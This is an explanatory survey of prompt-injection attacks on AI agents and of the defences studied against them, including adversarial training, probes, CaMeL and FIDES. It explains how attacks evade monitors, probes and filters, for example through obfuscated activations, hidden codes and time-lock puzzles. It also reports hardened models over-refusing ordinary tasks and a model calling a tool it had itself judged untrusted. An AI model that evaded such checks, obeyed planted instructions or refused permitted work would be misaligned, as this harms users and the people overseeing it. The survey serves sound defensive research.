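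ASIDE, by Egor Zverev and colleagues (2025), changes the model's architecture. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers before processing it, and ASIDE rotates that list by 90 degrees whenever the token belongs to the data. The same word therefore enters the model in a different form depending on its source, and an outsider cannot undo the rotation by choosing different words. The model still has to learn from training how to use this difference.

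Attackers who adapt to the defence have since beaten most of the early published versions. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure of Meta-SecAlign, SecAlign's successor, to training on weak attacks made from fixed templates and to an objective that penalises the model for drifting too far from its original, undefended behaviour. The penalty is meant to preserve the model's abilities, but on documents that contain attacks, it also limits how far training can move the model away from the behaviour the defender wants to remove.

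Their repair changes the point of comparison to what the original model would have done with the attack removed. Let *π* be the model in training, *π*<sub>0</sub> the original, *a* the good answer, *b* the answer that obeys the attack, *x* the clean input and *x*′ the same input with the attack added. Training then minimises

−log σ( β log [*π*(*a* | *x*′) / *π*<sub>0</sub>(*a* | *x*)] − β log [*π*(*b* | *x*′) / *π*<sub>0</sub>(*b* | *x*)] )

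where σ here is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how closely the model must stay to the comparison. The older objective had *x*′ in all four places. The team also strengthened the training attacks. For each example, an attacker model proposed eight planted instructions, a judge model scored how well each worked on the current version of the defender, and the best one went into the next round, for thirty rounds.

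The table gives the share of 1,024 test cases in which at least one of 800 attempts succeeded. The attempts used a search method that the training had not included.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign | 89.1% | 93.7% |
| With stronger training attacks | 29.2% | 60.9% |
| With stronger attacks and the new objective | 12.3% | 13.3% |

The only attacks used to train the larger model were those the search had found against the smaller one, but the protection carried over, including to other kinds of work. The training examples were simple requests with a piece of text attached, yet on 80 agent tasks, an attacker could break only 8.8% in 800 attempts, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign. A successful attack cost $34.90 on average, up from $5.92. These results are the best evidence here that a model can learn something more general than a list of known tricks.

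Chen and colleagues examined 147 of the attacks that still worked and found that they often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's own task. They expect future attackers to plant no instructions at all, only false information, such as an invented bug report, that leads the agent to conclude it should do what the attacker wants. The comparison with the experienced clerk is therefore only partly right, because she learned to recognise lies, while these models seem to have mostly learned whose orders to ignore.

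### Asking whether an action serves the task

A different kind of training shifts the model's attention from the suspicious text to its own next step. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that an attacker can always reword a planted instruction but cannot change the user's request. Their method, RETA, trains an agent to write out two checks before it acts. The agent first identifies any attempt in the latest tool result to redirect it, then asks whether its planned action follows from the user's request alone. Training rewards the agent for making these checks, finishing the user's task and not doing the attacker's.

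The evaluation of RETA used six adaptive attacks on 40 cases, chosen because the undefended model was vulnerable on them. On a small Qwen model, each attack succeeded in an average of 2.9% of the cases with RETA, 12.5% with Meta-SecAlign and 32.1% with no defense. The written reasoning seems to contribute a good deal. Adding it to a simpler version of the training lowered the success rate of one adaptive attack from 40.0% to 27.5%.

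The model does not always act on its reasoning, though. In some of the remaining failures, the model wrote that an instruction was untrusted and then called the tool that carried it out. He and colleagues suspect that this behavior survived because the reward depended mainly on the episode's outcome, and nothing checked whether each action matched the reasoning just before it.

### Inspecting what the model reads

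Developers can also leave the model as it is and train a second one to inspect its input. The simplest version is a classifier that labels each incoming document clean or suspicious. It takes little compute, and a developer can add it to a model that someone else built. But because it learns from examples of attacks, it tends to recognise them by their wording, and an attacker can often evade it by rephrasing a command so that it no longer sounds like one. In tests by He and colleagues, a classifier called PIGuard cut the success rate of fixed attacks on the small Qwen model from 33.3% to 3.3%. Against adaptive attacks on the 40 vulnerable cases, the average success rate was 33.8%, slightly higher than with no defence.

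A probe detects attacks from the model's internal activity instead of the words. In *Get my drift?* (2024), Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues compared a model's activity before and after it read an outside document, and trained a probe on the difference. A document that gives the model a new task shifts this activity recognisably, and the probe separated poisoned documents from clean ones almost perfectly, even for types of attack absent from its training data. To evade the probe, an attacker needs text that changes what the model does without causing that shift. Luke Bailey and colleagues showed in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) that this is possible for attackers who can see inside the model. Such attackers could often reduce the share of harmful requests that probes detected from 100% to zero. The mail assistant's attacker, who has only an ordinary subscription,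 would find this much harder.

### Size and thinking time

Greater general competence may not make a model more resistant to manipulation, so developers can't count on gaining resistance just by building larger models and letting them reason for longer. The Go programs are one reason for doubt, and the evidence from language models is mixed.

Nikolaus Howe and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked families of models that differed mainly in size. Larger models were not reliably more robust without adversarial training, but they needed fewer examples to learn to resist attacks when they were given it. However, when the defender doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, an attacker needed less than double their own to succeed as often as before. This disadvantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think very large models might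 eventually give the defender the advantage.

Giving models more time to reason looks more promising. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) let reasoning models think for longer about inputs that contained attacks, without adversarial training. In many of their tests, the attackers' success rate fell towards zero. It did not fall where the rules were ambiguous, because thinking longer does not close a loophole in a policy. Attackers could also sometimes get the model to think less, or to spend its time on something useless. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), Tong Wu and colleagues found that if attackers can access the intermediate reasoning, a longer chain gives them more to exploit and robustness falls.

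Newer results show how far targeted training can substitute for size and reasoning. Chen and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and ran it with reasoning switched off. On the 80 agent tasks, it roughly matched GPT-5.5, which has proprietary defences and which they believe is at least a hundred times larger. Size and reasoning together have not solved the problem either. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with its reasoning on and hidden from the attacker. It resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, but only 66% at the full query budget.

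### When more attacks train a weaker defence

To collect as many strong attacks as possible, developers commonly train an automated attacker with reinforcement learning and save every attack that succeeds. They then train the defender on the collection. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as the RETA paper, tested whether an attacker that succeeds more often also produces better training material.

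Researchers ran two existing automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 pairs of tasks, one the user wants done and one the attacker wants done. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and produced 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the model on each set of successful attacks and tested both copies on 40 task pairs from a different benchmark. They used three attacks that neither copy had been trained on, one fixed and two that could adapt over about 250 attempts per pair, and took the highest of the three success rates as the worst case.

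The larger collection of attacks produced the weaker defence. Attackers broke 47.5% of the test pairs when the model was trained on 7,132 attacks and 27.5% when it was trained on 4,282. He et al. repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a second training method, in which the model imitates recordings of correct behaviour. The table also includes the collection from the attacker they propose.

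| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11 of 40) | 47.5% (19) | 20.0% (8) |
| Qwen, imitation | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) | 2.5% (1) |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) | 10.0% (4) |
| Llama, imitation | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) | 5.0% (2) |

PISmith's collection gave the worse defence in three of the four setups. The explanation He and colleagues offer is mode collapse, in which a system under training settles on a few outputs that earn reward and stops exploring. Once an automated attacker finds a trick that works, it can earn more reward by applying the trick to more tasks than by looking for another. Training somewhat encourages both attackers to vary their output, but this encouragement depends on wording, so rephrasing the same trick is enough. A defender that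 trains on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist only that trick. The Go programs that trained against ring attacks had a similar problem.

To check this, He and colleagues had a language model describe the strategy behind each collected attack. They then reduced the descriptions to a list of basic strategies using dictionary learning, which finds a small set of recurring elements that can be combined to rebuild many items. A grader model scored from 0 to 1 how well the list accounted for attacks outside the collection. The score for RL-Hammer levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama as its collection grew. The score for PISmith stagnated or drifted down after the first two of nine measurements.

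He and colleagues fixed this by including the same score in the attacker's reward. A successful attack earns a bonus of 1 minus its score, so a familiar strategy in new words earns almost nothing. The program keeps rebuilding the list so that new discoveries soon count as familiar. The resulting collections reached scores of about 0.60 and 0.77 and gave the best defence in all four setups. For the complete system, He and colleagues also changed the defender's training. The defender makes checks like RETA's and receives feedback on each token, based on whether the model would be more likely to write that token if told to ignore the attack or if told to obey it. Across three models, the two adaptive attacks then succeeded on between 0% and 10% of the 40 pairs.

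The result is a useful warning, but the evidence for it is weak. In three of the four setups, the two older collections differ by only one or two test pairs, and one of those differences is in the opposite direction. The fourth shows a larger gap of eight pairs, but even that would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance if the two runs were independent samples. On Llama, the collections were also nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks), so those comparisons provide little evidence about the effect of quantity.

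The size of a training set can't by itself cause the harm either, because PIPETTE's collections were the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen and 2,112 on Llama. Variety is a plausible explanation for their success, but they also contained more attacks. He and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown poor variety to be the only cause, that nobody has checked the grader model against human judgement, and that a larger attack budget might produce more successful attacks. A model with only 4 billion parameters wrote the adaptive attacks. The safest conclusion is that the number of successful attacks in a training set is a poor measure of what a defender will learn from it.

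### Refused and abandoned work

Hardening a model always risks making it refuse ordinary requests too, since a mail assistant that refused every request would resist every attack. In the PIPETTE experiments, the undefended Llama model completed 39 of 97 ordinary tasks with no attack present, but only 15 after imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks. He et al. think that a model trained this way may learn to stop whenever a document contains anything phrased as a command. With their own method, the model avoided this loss and completed 40 tasks.

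How much a model refuses depends partly on what its developers reward. Guo and colleagues included training tasks that look forbidden but are not, such as revealing a password that the system prompt describes as not confidential. When they left these tasks out, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but helpfulness on safety-sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. A developer who looked only at robustness would have preferred the less helpful model. Even with those tasks included, training lowered the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat from 71% to 66%.

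Commercial models show signs of the same problem. On AgentDyn, a set of 60 harmless tasks in which the agent must change its plans based on what it reads, Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0%, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5 and 71.7% for the small undefended Qwen model. They attribute much of Opus 5's shortfall to excessive refusals. Their hardened version of Qwen scored the same 71.7% as the original, so it seems a model can be hardened without completing fewer harmless tasks.

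The trade-off between resisting manipulation and completing the task is hardest to avoid when the task depends on what an outsider wrote. An assistant that has to pay an invoice must take the amount from the invoice. In some of RETA's failures, the model treated such details as unsafe and abandoned the task when it rejected the attack. *No More, No Less* (2026) examines a related problem in terminal agents, which work with files that contain both necessary and irrelevant instructions. Defences that filter suspicious text made the agents follow fewer irrelevant instructions, but the agents also missed useful ones and finished fewer tasks. Gentler defences, which only mark outside text or remind the agent of its task, preserved more of the useful behaviour but blocked fewer irrelevant instructions.

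## The case for limiting what a manipulated system can do

OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer-service worker. An employer can't stop customers from lying to the worker, but it can cap the refunds she pays out, which limits how much a successful lie costs. OpenAI's March 2026 statement recommends that developers ask what controls they would place on a person in the agent's position, and then build those controls. On this view, people can trust a system even though someone will occasionally fool its model, provided the rest of the system limits the damage.

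Attackers can keep trying, which is one reason to expect some attacks to succeed. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63.0% with a hundred. Training had made attacks less likely to succeed, but it did not limit the damage a successful one could do.

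Filters have a different problem, because an attack can read like ordinary office mail. OpenAI quotes part of an email that outside researchers used to attack ChatGPT in 2025. It looks like a routine follow-up to a meeting, and it claims that the recipient's assistant already has full authority to look up employee details and submit them to a compliance system. The email is an attack because that claim is false, and a filter could catch it only with information about who had authorised what in that office. This is why OpenAI compares filtering to detecting a lie.

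### Sources and sinks

OpenAI's alternative draws on source-sink analysis, a method from software security. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, and an attack needs both. The mail assistant's sources include every incoming message. Its sinks include sending mail and opening links, since a web address can carry stolen data to whoever runs the site. Closing the sources would stop the assistant from reading mail, so the controls have to go on the sinks.

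According to OpenAI, attacks on ChatGPT most often try to make it send secret information from a conversation to a third party, and most of the attempts it knows of fail because the model refuses. A check called Safe Url is meant to catch the rest by detecting when the assistant is about to send a third party information it learned in the conversation. The system then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way to do the task. The check works without determining whether the email that prompted the transmission was honest. OpenAI gives no figures for how often Safe Url misses a leak or interrupts harmless work.

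### Fewer powers

A much older control is least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the powers its task requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it in their 1975 principles of computer security. An assistant summarising someone's mail needs to read messages but not send them. If it logs in as that person, though, it can do everything that person can. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is allowed to do there.

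*Progent* (2025) applies least privilege to each tool call. Its rules define which tools an agent may use, under what conditions, and what happens when a call breaks a rule. For example, an office could allow payments only to listed accounts and below a certain amount. An ordinary program checks every call against the rules before it takes effect, so no wording in an email can create an exception.

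Different requests need different tools, so Progent can have a language model draft the rules for each request and revise them as results come in. This brings back some of the original weakness because, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out, an instruction planted in a tool's result may lead the model to loosen the rules.

### Two out of three

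Some rules restrict combinations of powers. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", gave the best-known warning about such a combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). The combination is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally "in a way that could be used to steal your data". An attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into sending out private data. Willison advises people who assemble their own tools to avoid the combination entirely. His warning concerns only data theft, so it doesn't cover an agent that can delete files but can't send data out.

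Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader. It says that an agent should have no more than two of the following properties within a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" covers deleting a file or making a payment. The rule allows an agent to have all three in one session if it needs them, but the agent must not then operate autonomously. It requires, at a minimum, supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta presents the rule as a temporary measure until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably.

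Meta's example is an inbox assistant. Its developers could let it read mail only from trusted senders, deny it access to private data, or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. Each restriction removes something the user probably wanted. An agent can also change configuration during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. But the rule is coarse, because a single outside email makes the whole session count as exposed.

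### Labels that follow the data

Tracking each piece of data separately allows finer distinctions. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches labels to everything an agent handles. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label can list the people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the result counts as trusted only if both were trusted, and its permitted readers are

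readers(*x*, *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If Ann and Bob may read a budget, and Bob and Carol may read a memo, a summary that draws on both may go only to Bob. A policy engine checks the labels against the rules before any consequential action. For example, a rule could stop the agent from emailing an external address while its context contains an untrusted message.

If FIDES did only this, the mail assistant would lose most of its usefulness after reading one outside email, since everything it did next would count as untrusted. To avoid this, FIDES stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the planner, which decides the next step, only the variable's name. When the planner needs information from the text, an isolated model with no tools reads the text and replies in a fixed format, such as a date or a yes or no. The reply may be false, but its format is too restricted to carry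 a planted instruction to the planner.

Hiding text also limits what an agent can do. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one fixed sequence of actions completes it whatever the stored data contain. If *S*(*d*) is the set of action sequences that complete the task when the data are *d*, and *D* is the set of possible data, the condition is

⋂<sub>*d*∈*D*</sub> *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅

A planner that never sees what its variables contain can complete only data-independent tasks, meaning tasks whose actions can be chosen without reading the data. Forwarding the latest invoice to an accountant is such a task, but doing everything on a to-do list is not, because the list determines the actions.

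### Sending Bob the report

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, fixes the plan before any model reads outside text. It builds on a design from Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), in which one model takes the user's request and has access to tools, while a second model reads untrusted text and has none. Suppose the office worker types "Send Bob the report he asked for in the meeting notes." The planning model sees only that sentence. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, roughly like this:

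```
notes   = find_meeting_notes()
title   = ask_reader("Which report did Bob ask for?", notes)
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
report  = fetch_file(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=report)
```

`ask_reader` passes the notes to the isolated model, which returns only the requested item. An interpreter, an ordinary program, runs the lines and calls the tools. The planning model never receives the notes, so nothing in them can add a sixth step.

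The interpreter also labels each value with its sources and its permitted readers, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes. In this example the labels might be:

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | A shared file that several people can edit | Everyone at the meeting |
| `title`, `address` | The isolated model's reading of `notes` | Everyone at the meeting |
| `report` | The company drive, selected using `title` | Everyone with access to that file |

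Before the last line runs, a policy checks the requested action, its arguments and their labels to determine whether to allow it. Suppose the policy allows an email if the recipient is a known contact with permission to read the attachment, and otherwise requires the user's approval. Bob meets both conditions, so the system sends him the report.

Suppose an attacker tampers with the notes. A planted command to forward the whole inbox fails, because the plan contains no such step and the only model that reads the command has no tools. But if the attacker replaces Bob's address with their own, Willison's original design would run the plan as written and send them the report, as the DeepMind researchers showed. CaMeL would stop and ask the user first, because its policy covers unknown addresses that come from the notes.

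Other changes are harder to stop. If the altered notes say that Bob asked for the salary file, the policy blocks the email as long as Bob has no access to salaries. But if the notes name last year's report instead of this year's, every check passes and Bob gets the wrong document. False data gets through whenever it leads to an action that the policy allows. If the user had asked for a summary of the notes, the false statement would appear in the summary. CaMeL is not designed to prevent this kind of harm, so it does not cover work whose whole product is a judgement, such as a review.

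CaMeL's designers also showed that it can leak information indirectly. In one case, an attacker triggers an error, and the program's response reveals something about private data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the problem to Python, whose error handling and flexible data types make it hard to guarantee where information will flow.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these systems on *AgentDojo* (2024), a simulated environment with 97 tasks, such as paying bills and booking hotels, and 629 security test cases that combine those tasks with planted attacks. In its developers' own tests, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack covered by its threat model succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Progent's developers report that it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from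 39.9% to 1.0%.

Costa and colleagues found that FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark when it had suitable policies. With those policies, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. Hiding text from the planner was not enough by itself, because practical attacks still succeeded against FIDES without policy checks.

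All these attacks came from a fixed list. *AutoDojo* instead revised its attacks over six rounds against each defended agent, based only on which attempts had succeeded. The table shows its results for GPT-4o-mini on banking, team-chat and travel tasks, with attack figures given as shares of 389 test cases. It includes PIGuard, the filter from the previous section, for comparison. DRIFT derives limits from an initial plan and uses a language model to judge departures from that plan.

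| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 59% | 52% |
| PIGuard | 44% | 0% | 28% |
| Progent | 63% | 8% | 8% |
| ROPE | 60% | 6% | 4% |
| DRIFT | 49% | 3% | 6% |
| CaMeL | 26% | 0% | Under 1% |

The adaptive attack did slightly worse than the fixed one against the undefended agent, partly because AutoDojo requires each new attack to differ from the ones it started with. Adapting made the attack much more effective against PIGuard, but only slightly more effective against the systems that restrict actions. Among those systems, the largest relative increase in successful attacks was against DRIFT, which relies on a model's judgement while it runs. This supports the idea that a fixed check on actions is harder to get around than a check on wording.

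CaMeL gave the best protection but completed the fewest tasks. The 77% that its developers reported came from o3, a much stronger reasoning model than GPT-4o-mini, so part of the gap may be due to the model that wrote the plans. A gap remained with a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with which CaMeL completed 40% of the tasks and the undefended agent completed 70%. CaMeL's protection was also imperfect with GPT-5.4-mini, where the fixed attack succeeded in 5% of travel cases.

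### An attack on the rule-writer

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026) argues that researchers may be repeating an old mistake with systems that restrict actions, which had not been independently tested on a common standard against attacks adapted to them. Twelve earlier defences that relied on the model or on filters had mostly reported almost no successful attacks. Other researchers then adapted their attacks to the defences, and these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

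LaunchSafe, a company that builds agent-security tools, ran a small test of an adaptive attack against Progent. It used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write Progent's rules. The attack targeted the rule-writing model by presenting the attacker's action as a harmless step that the user had already authorised. If this worked, the model would widen the agent's permissions, and Progent's fixed check would let the action through.

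| Condition | Attack succeeded (mean of three sets of tasks) | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

Three runs gave similar results, so chance variation between runs is not a serious worry, but the strength of the attack is. The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, and LaunchSafe suspects that making the request sound harmless to the rule-writer also made the agent less likely to obey it. The low figure may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. The tests covered only eight user tasks in each of three sets, and in one set every attack failed even without Progent, which lowers all the averages. LaunchSafe also did not try an attack that uses only actions the rules already permit, which is the obvious way around a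 fixed check. The defence also needed about fifteen times as many model calls per task.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Lost usefulness is the most serious objection to these designs, and AgentDojo understates the loss. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through. All of the AgentDyn tasks require this, and each includes at least one outside instruction that the agent needs to follow, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. With no attack present, an undefended GPT-4o agent completed 53% of these tasks. It completed 30% with DRIFT, 7% with Progent and none with CaMeL.

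CaMeL scored zero with all four models in the main comparison because it writes its whole program before it has seen anything. Progent failed because it assigned permissions badly when it had more tools to choose from, and over a long task the errors added up until it had blocked almost every useful tool. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking for confirmation, which may have lowered the scores of designs that refer doubtful cases to a person, but that probably can't explain all of a drop from 53% to zero. Meta SecAlign, which relies on training instead, completed 55% of tasks, although attackers succeeded in 9% of the test cases.

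AutoDojo shows how the security and the lost usefulness are connected. It sorts tasks by whether the user specifies everything ("change my address to this one"), leaves out a detail ("pay the bill in this file"), or has the system follow instructions in the material it reads ("do everything on my to-do list"). With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17% of the fully specified cases and 54% of those where the instructions came from the material. With Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, the rate was at most 11% in every category on the three main models. For many of the most open-ended requests, Progent and DRIFT allowed only read-only tools, which would block a 'planted' payment but also a genuine one on the user's to-do list.

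Supporters of these designs accept much of this. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a 2025 paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations. The researchers say that their designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, and they consider this a worthwhile trade for security. That trade works well for a payroll assistant that does the same six things every month, but it is less helpful to someone who bought a general assistant so that she wouldn't have to spell out each step.

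A more ambitious reply is that better designs will lose less usefulness. ROPE offers some support. With GPT-4o-mini, it completed 43% of the AgentDyn tasks, compared with 47% for the undefended agent, and reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 59% to 3%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, task completion fell further, from 37% to 25%. These figures come from AutoDojo, which shares several authors with ROPE, so an independent test would be valuable. Wang and colleagues' survey, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, tested representative defences on tasks where the agent has to act on what it finds, and no single approach combined high trustworthiness, high usefulness and speed.

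### Who writes the rules

A fixed check can only enforce the rules it is given. The CaMeL paper concedes that users have to specify and maintain security policies. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomes the design but says asking ordinary users to think about such policies makes him "deeply nervous". He has worked on application security for two decades and still finds access rules hard to get right. An error in a rule can do as much damage as a fooled model. If the office's policy treats everyone inside the company as a known contact, an attacker who takes over one colleague's account can receive whatever that colleague is allowed to read.

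The labels can also be wrong from the start. Most of these systems treat everything the user types as trusted, so if someone tricks the user into pasting a hostile paragraph into her request, it goes straight to the planner. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports that the deployed form of FIDES treats data with a missing label as trusted.

One response is to leave the rules to specialists. Willison hopes for well-chosen defaults and a clear interface, and Meta suggests labeling each tool with whichever of the three risky properties it has, so that a system could apply the Rule of Two automatically. Progent includes a model that drafts rules and programs that check them for mistakes. Companies already manage rules about who may approve which payment, so this work is familiar in an office with a security team, but a person who connects a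 dozen tools at home has no such help.

### Who approves the exceptions

When a rule neither clearly allows nor clearly forbids an action, most of these designs ask the user, which works only if she reads the question. Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts stop considering them, and Meta acknowledges that its rule can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email in 2025 when he was tired from jet lag. An attacker can also make a request look like something the user expects, so that she approves it.

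The usual reply is to ask the user less often. Safe Url interrupts only when information from the conversation is about to be sent elsewhere, and FIDES uses its labels to allow more actions without asking. When questions are rare and name a specific file and an unfamiliar address, the user has a real chance to notice a problem. Meta also hopes that other AI agents may eventually do some of the supervision, but an AI overseer that reads the same material could be deceived by it too.

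Some work, though, consists entirely of doubtful cases. If a user asks her assistant to read each email and add any meeting requests to her calendar, outsiders are supposed to determine what it does. Asking her about every entry would leave her doing most of the work, while adding entries without asking would let anyone write to her calendar. If the assistant can only read email and add calendar entries, the harm is limited to false appointments, which she may well accept. If it also pays invoices, even the narrowest useful permission would let it pay some false ones, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* says that nobody has a principled account of which tasks of this kind can be made secure.

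## The case that manipulation cannot be ruled out and some work should be withheld

Some critics point to the limits of training, filters and fixed rules. They argue that if nobody can guarantee a language model will resist manipulation, an organisation shouldn't give it work in which strangers supply the material and one mistake could be ruinous. They think people or simpler software should do that work instead.

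The strongest version of this argument assumes that an attacker can keep trying, even if attacks are difficult, and that one success can do more harm than years of good service can make up for. Both assumptions are plausible for the mail assistant, whose attackers can practise in private and keep sending emails for months. A low success rate is not very reassuring when attackers are working to raise it. Sceptics therefore want a guarantee for such work, and they can cite mathematical proofs that no guarantee is possible.

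Most of those proofs concern jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and may not apply to prompt injection. To justify withholding the work, a proof would also have to show that the rate of successful attacks can't be low. Showing that it can't be zero isn't enough, because a bank could tolerate one successful forgery in ten million.

### Rare behaviour and long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied jailbreaks. They treat a model as a blend of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

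*P* = *α* *P*<sub>−</sub> + (1 − *α*) *P*<sub>+</sub>

*P*<sub>−</sub> and *P*<sub>+</sub> are the probabilities that the bad and good components give to a piece of text, and *α* is the bad component's starting weight. Training can make *α* tiny. But a model adapts to the text in front of it, and a prompt that resembles the bad component's writing raises that component's weight. If each sentence of the prompt is typically *e*<sup>*β*</sup> times as likely under the bad component as under the good one, then after *n* sentences the odds of bad to good are about

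*α* / (1 − *α*) × *e*<sup>*βn*</sup>

This grows so fast that a small starting weight gives little protection. With *β* = 10, a component that starts at one in a billion reaches equal weight after about two sentences, and one in a trillion after about three. Wolf and colleagues estimated *β* at 5 to 20 for Llama models. They also trained a copy of Llama 2 to be disagreeable and gave its sentences to the normal chat version, which began to behave the same way after about three.

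The theorem assumes that *α* is above zero, that the two components remain distinguishable however long the prompt gets, and that the model's parameters stay fixed. It guarantees that some prompt will make the model behave almost as badly as its bad component. It doesn't estimate how often real attackers would find such a prompt, so it rules out a perfect record but leaves a low failure rate possible. Wolf and colleagues note that limiting prompt length might offer some protection. Such a limit is practical for a bank's chat window, but not for manuscripts submitted to a conference, which have to be long.

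The theorem applies only partly to prompt injection, because it scores each sentence as good or bad regardless of who asked for it. For example, "Here is the file you wanted" is fine for an assistant to send to the user's accountant but harmful to send to a thief.

### Text in disguise

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, examined filters that judge text by its meaning, again with the user as the attacker. One of their results relies on Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can determine what an arbitrary computer program will do. A filter therefore can't identify every malicious program a model might write. They acknowledge that the theorem applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but detecting malicious software is also hard on real computers.

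Their other main result covers texts of limited length. For any output that a filter forbids, there is a reversible code that turns it into one the filter allows. If the model can apply the code and the user can undo it, the user gets the forbidden content. Without information about which codes the user knows, a filter must block everything to guarantee that this never happens. This standard is so strict that someone checking outgoing letters by hand would fail it too, since two correspondents can agree that any sentence stands for any other. The proof rules out a guarantee but doesn't estimate how often a filter would fail.

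Glukhov and colleagues were writing about misuse, but codes also matter for prompt injection, because a manipulated mail assistant could put a confidential figure into code before sending it. Simple checks may still work well in practice. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, hid secrets in system prompts and tested nine defences against an attacker that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, but no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks when hard-coded checks screened the model's output. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which promotes its own tools for verifying such defences, so an independent test would be useful.

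### Puzzles that a filter has no time to solve

A filter normally uses much less compute than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* how an attacker could exploit that difference with a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a long computation to solve.

A language model writes by choosing at random among likely next words. In the proof, the attacker uses a puzzle to determine those choices, so the prompt looks like a harmless one. The target model recovers the puzzle from the words, solves it and follows the instruction inside. If time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers assume, a filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time and can't distinguish these prompts from harmless ones.

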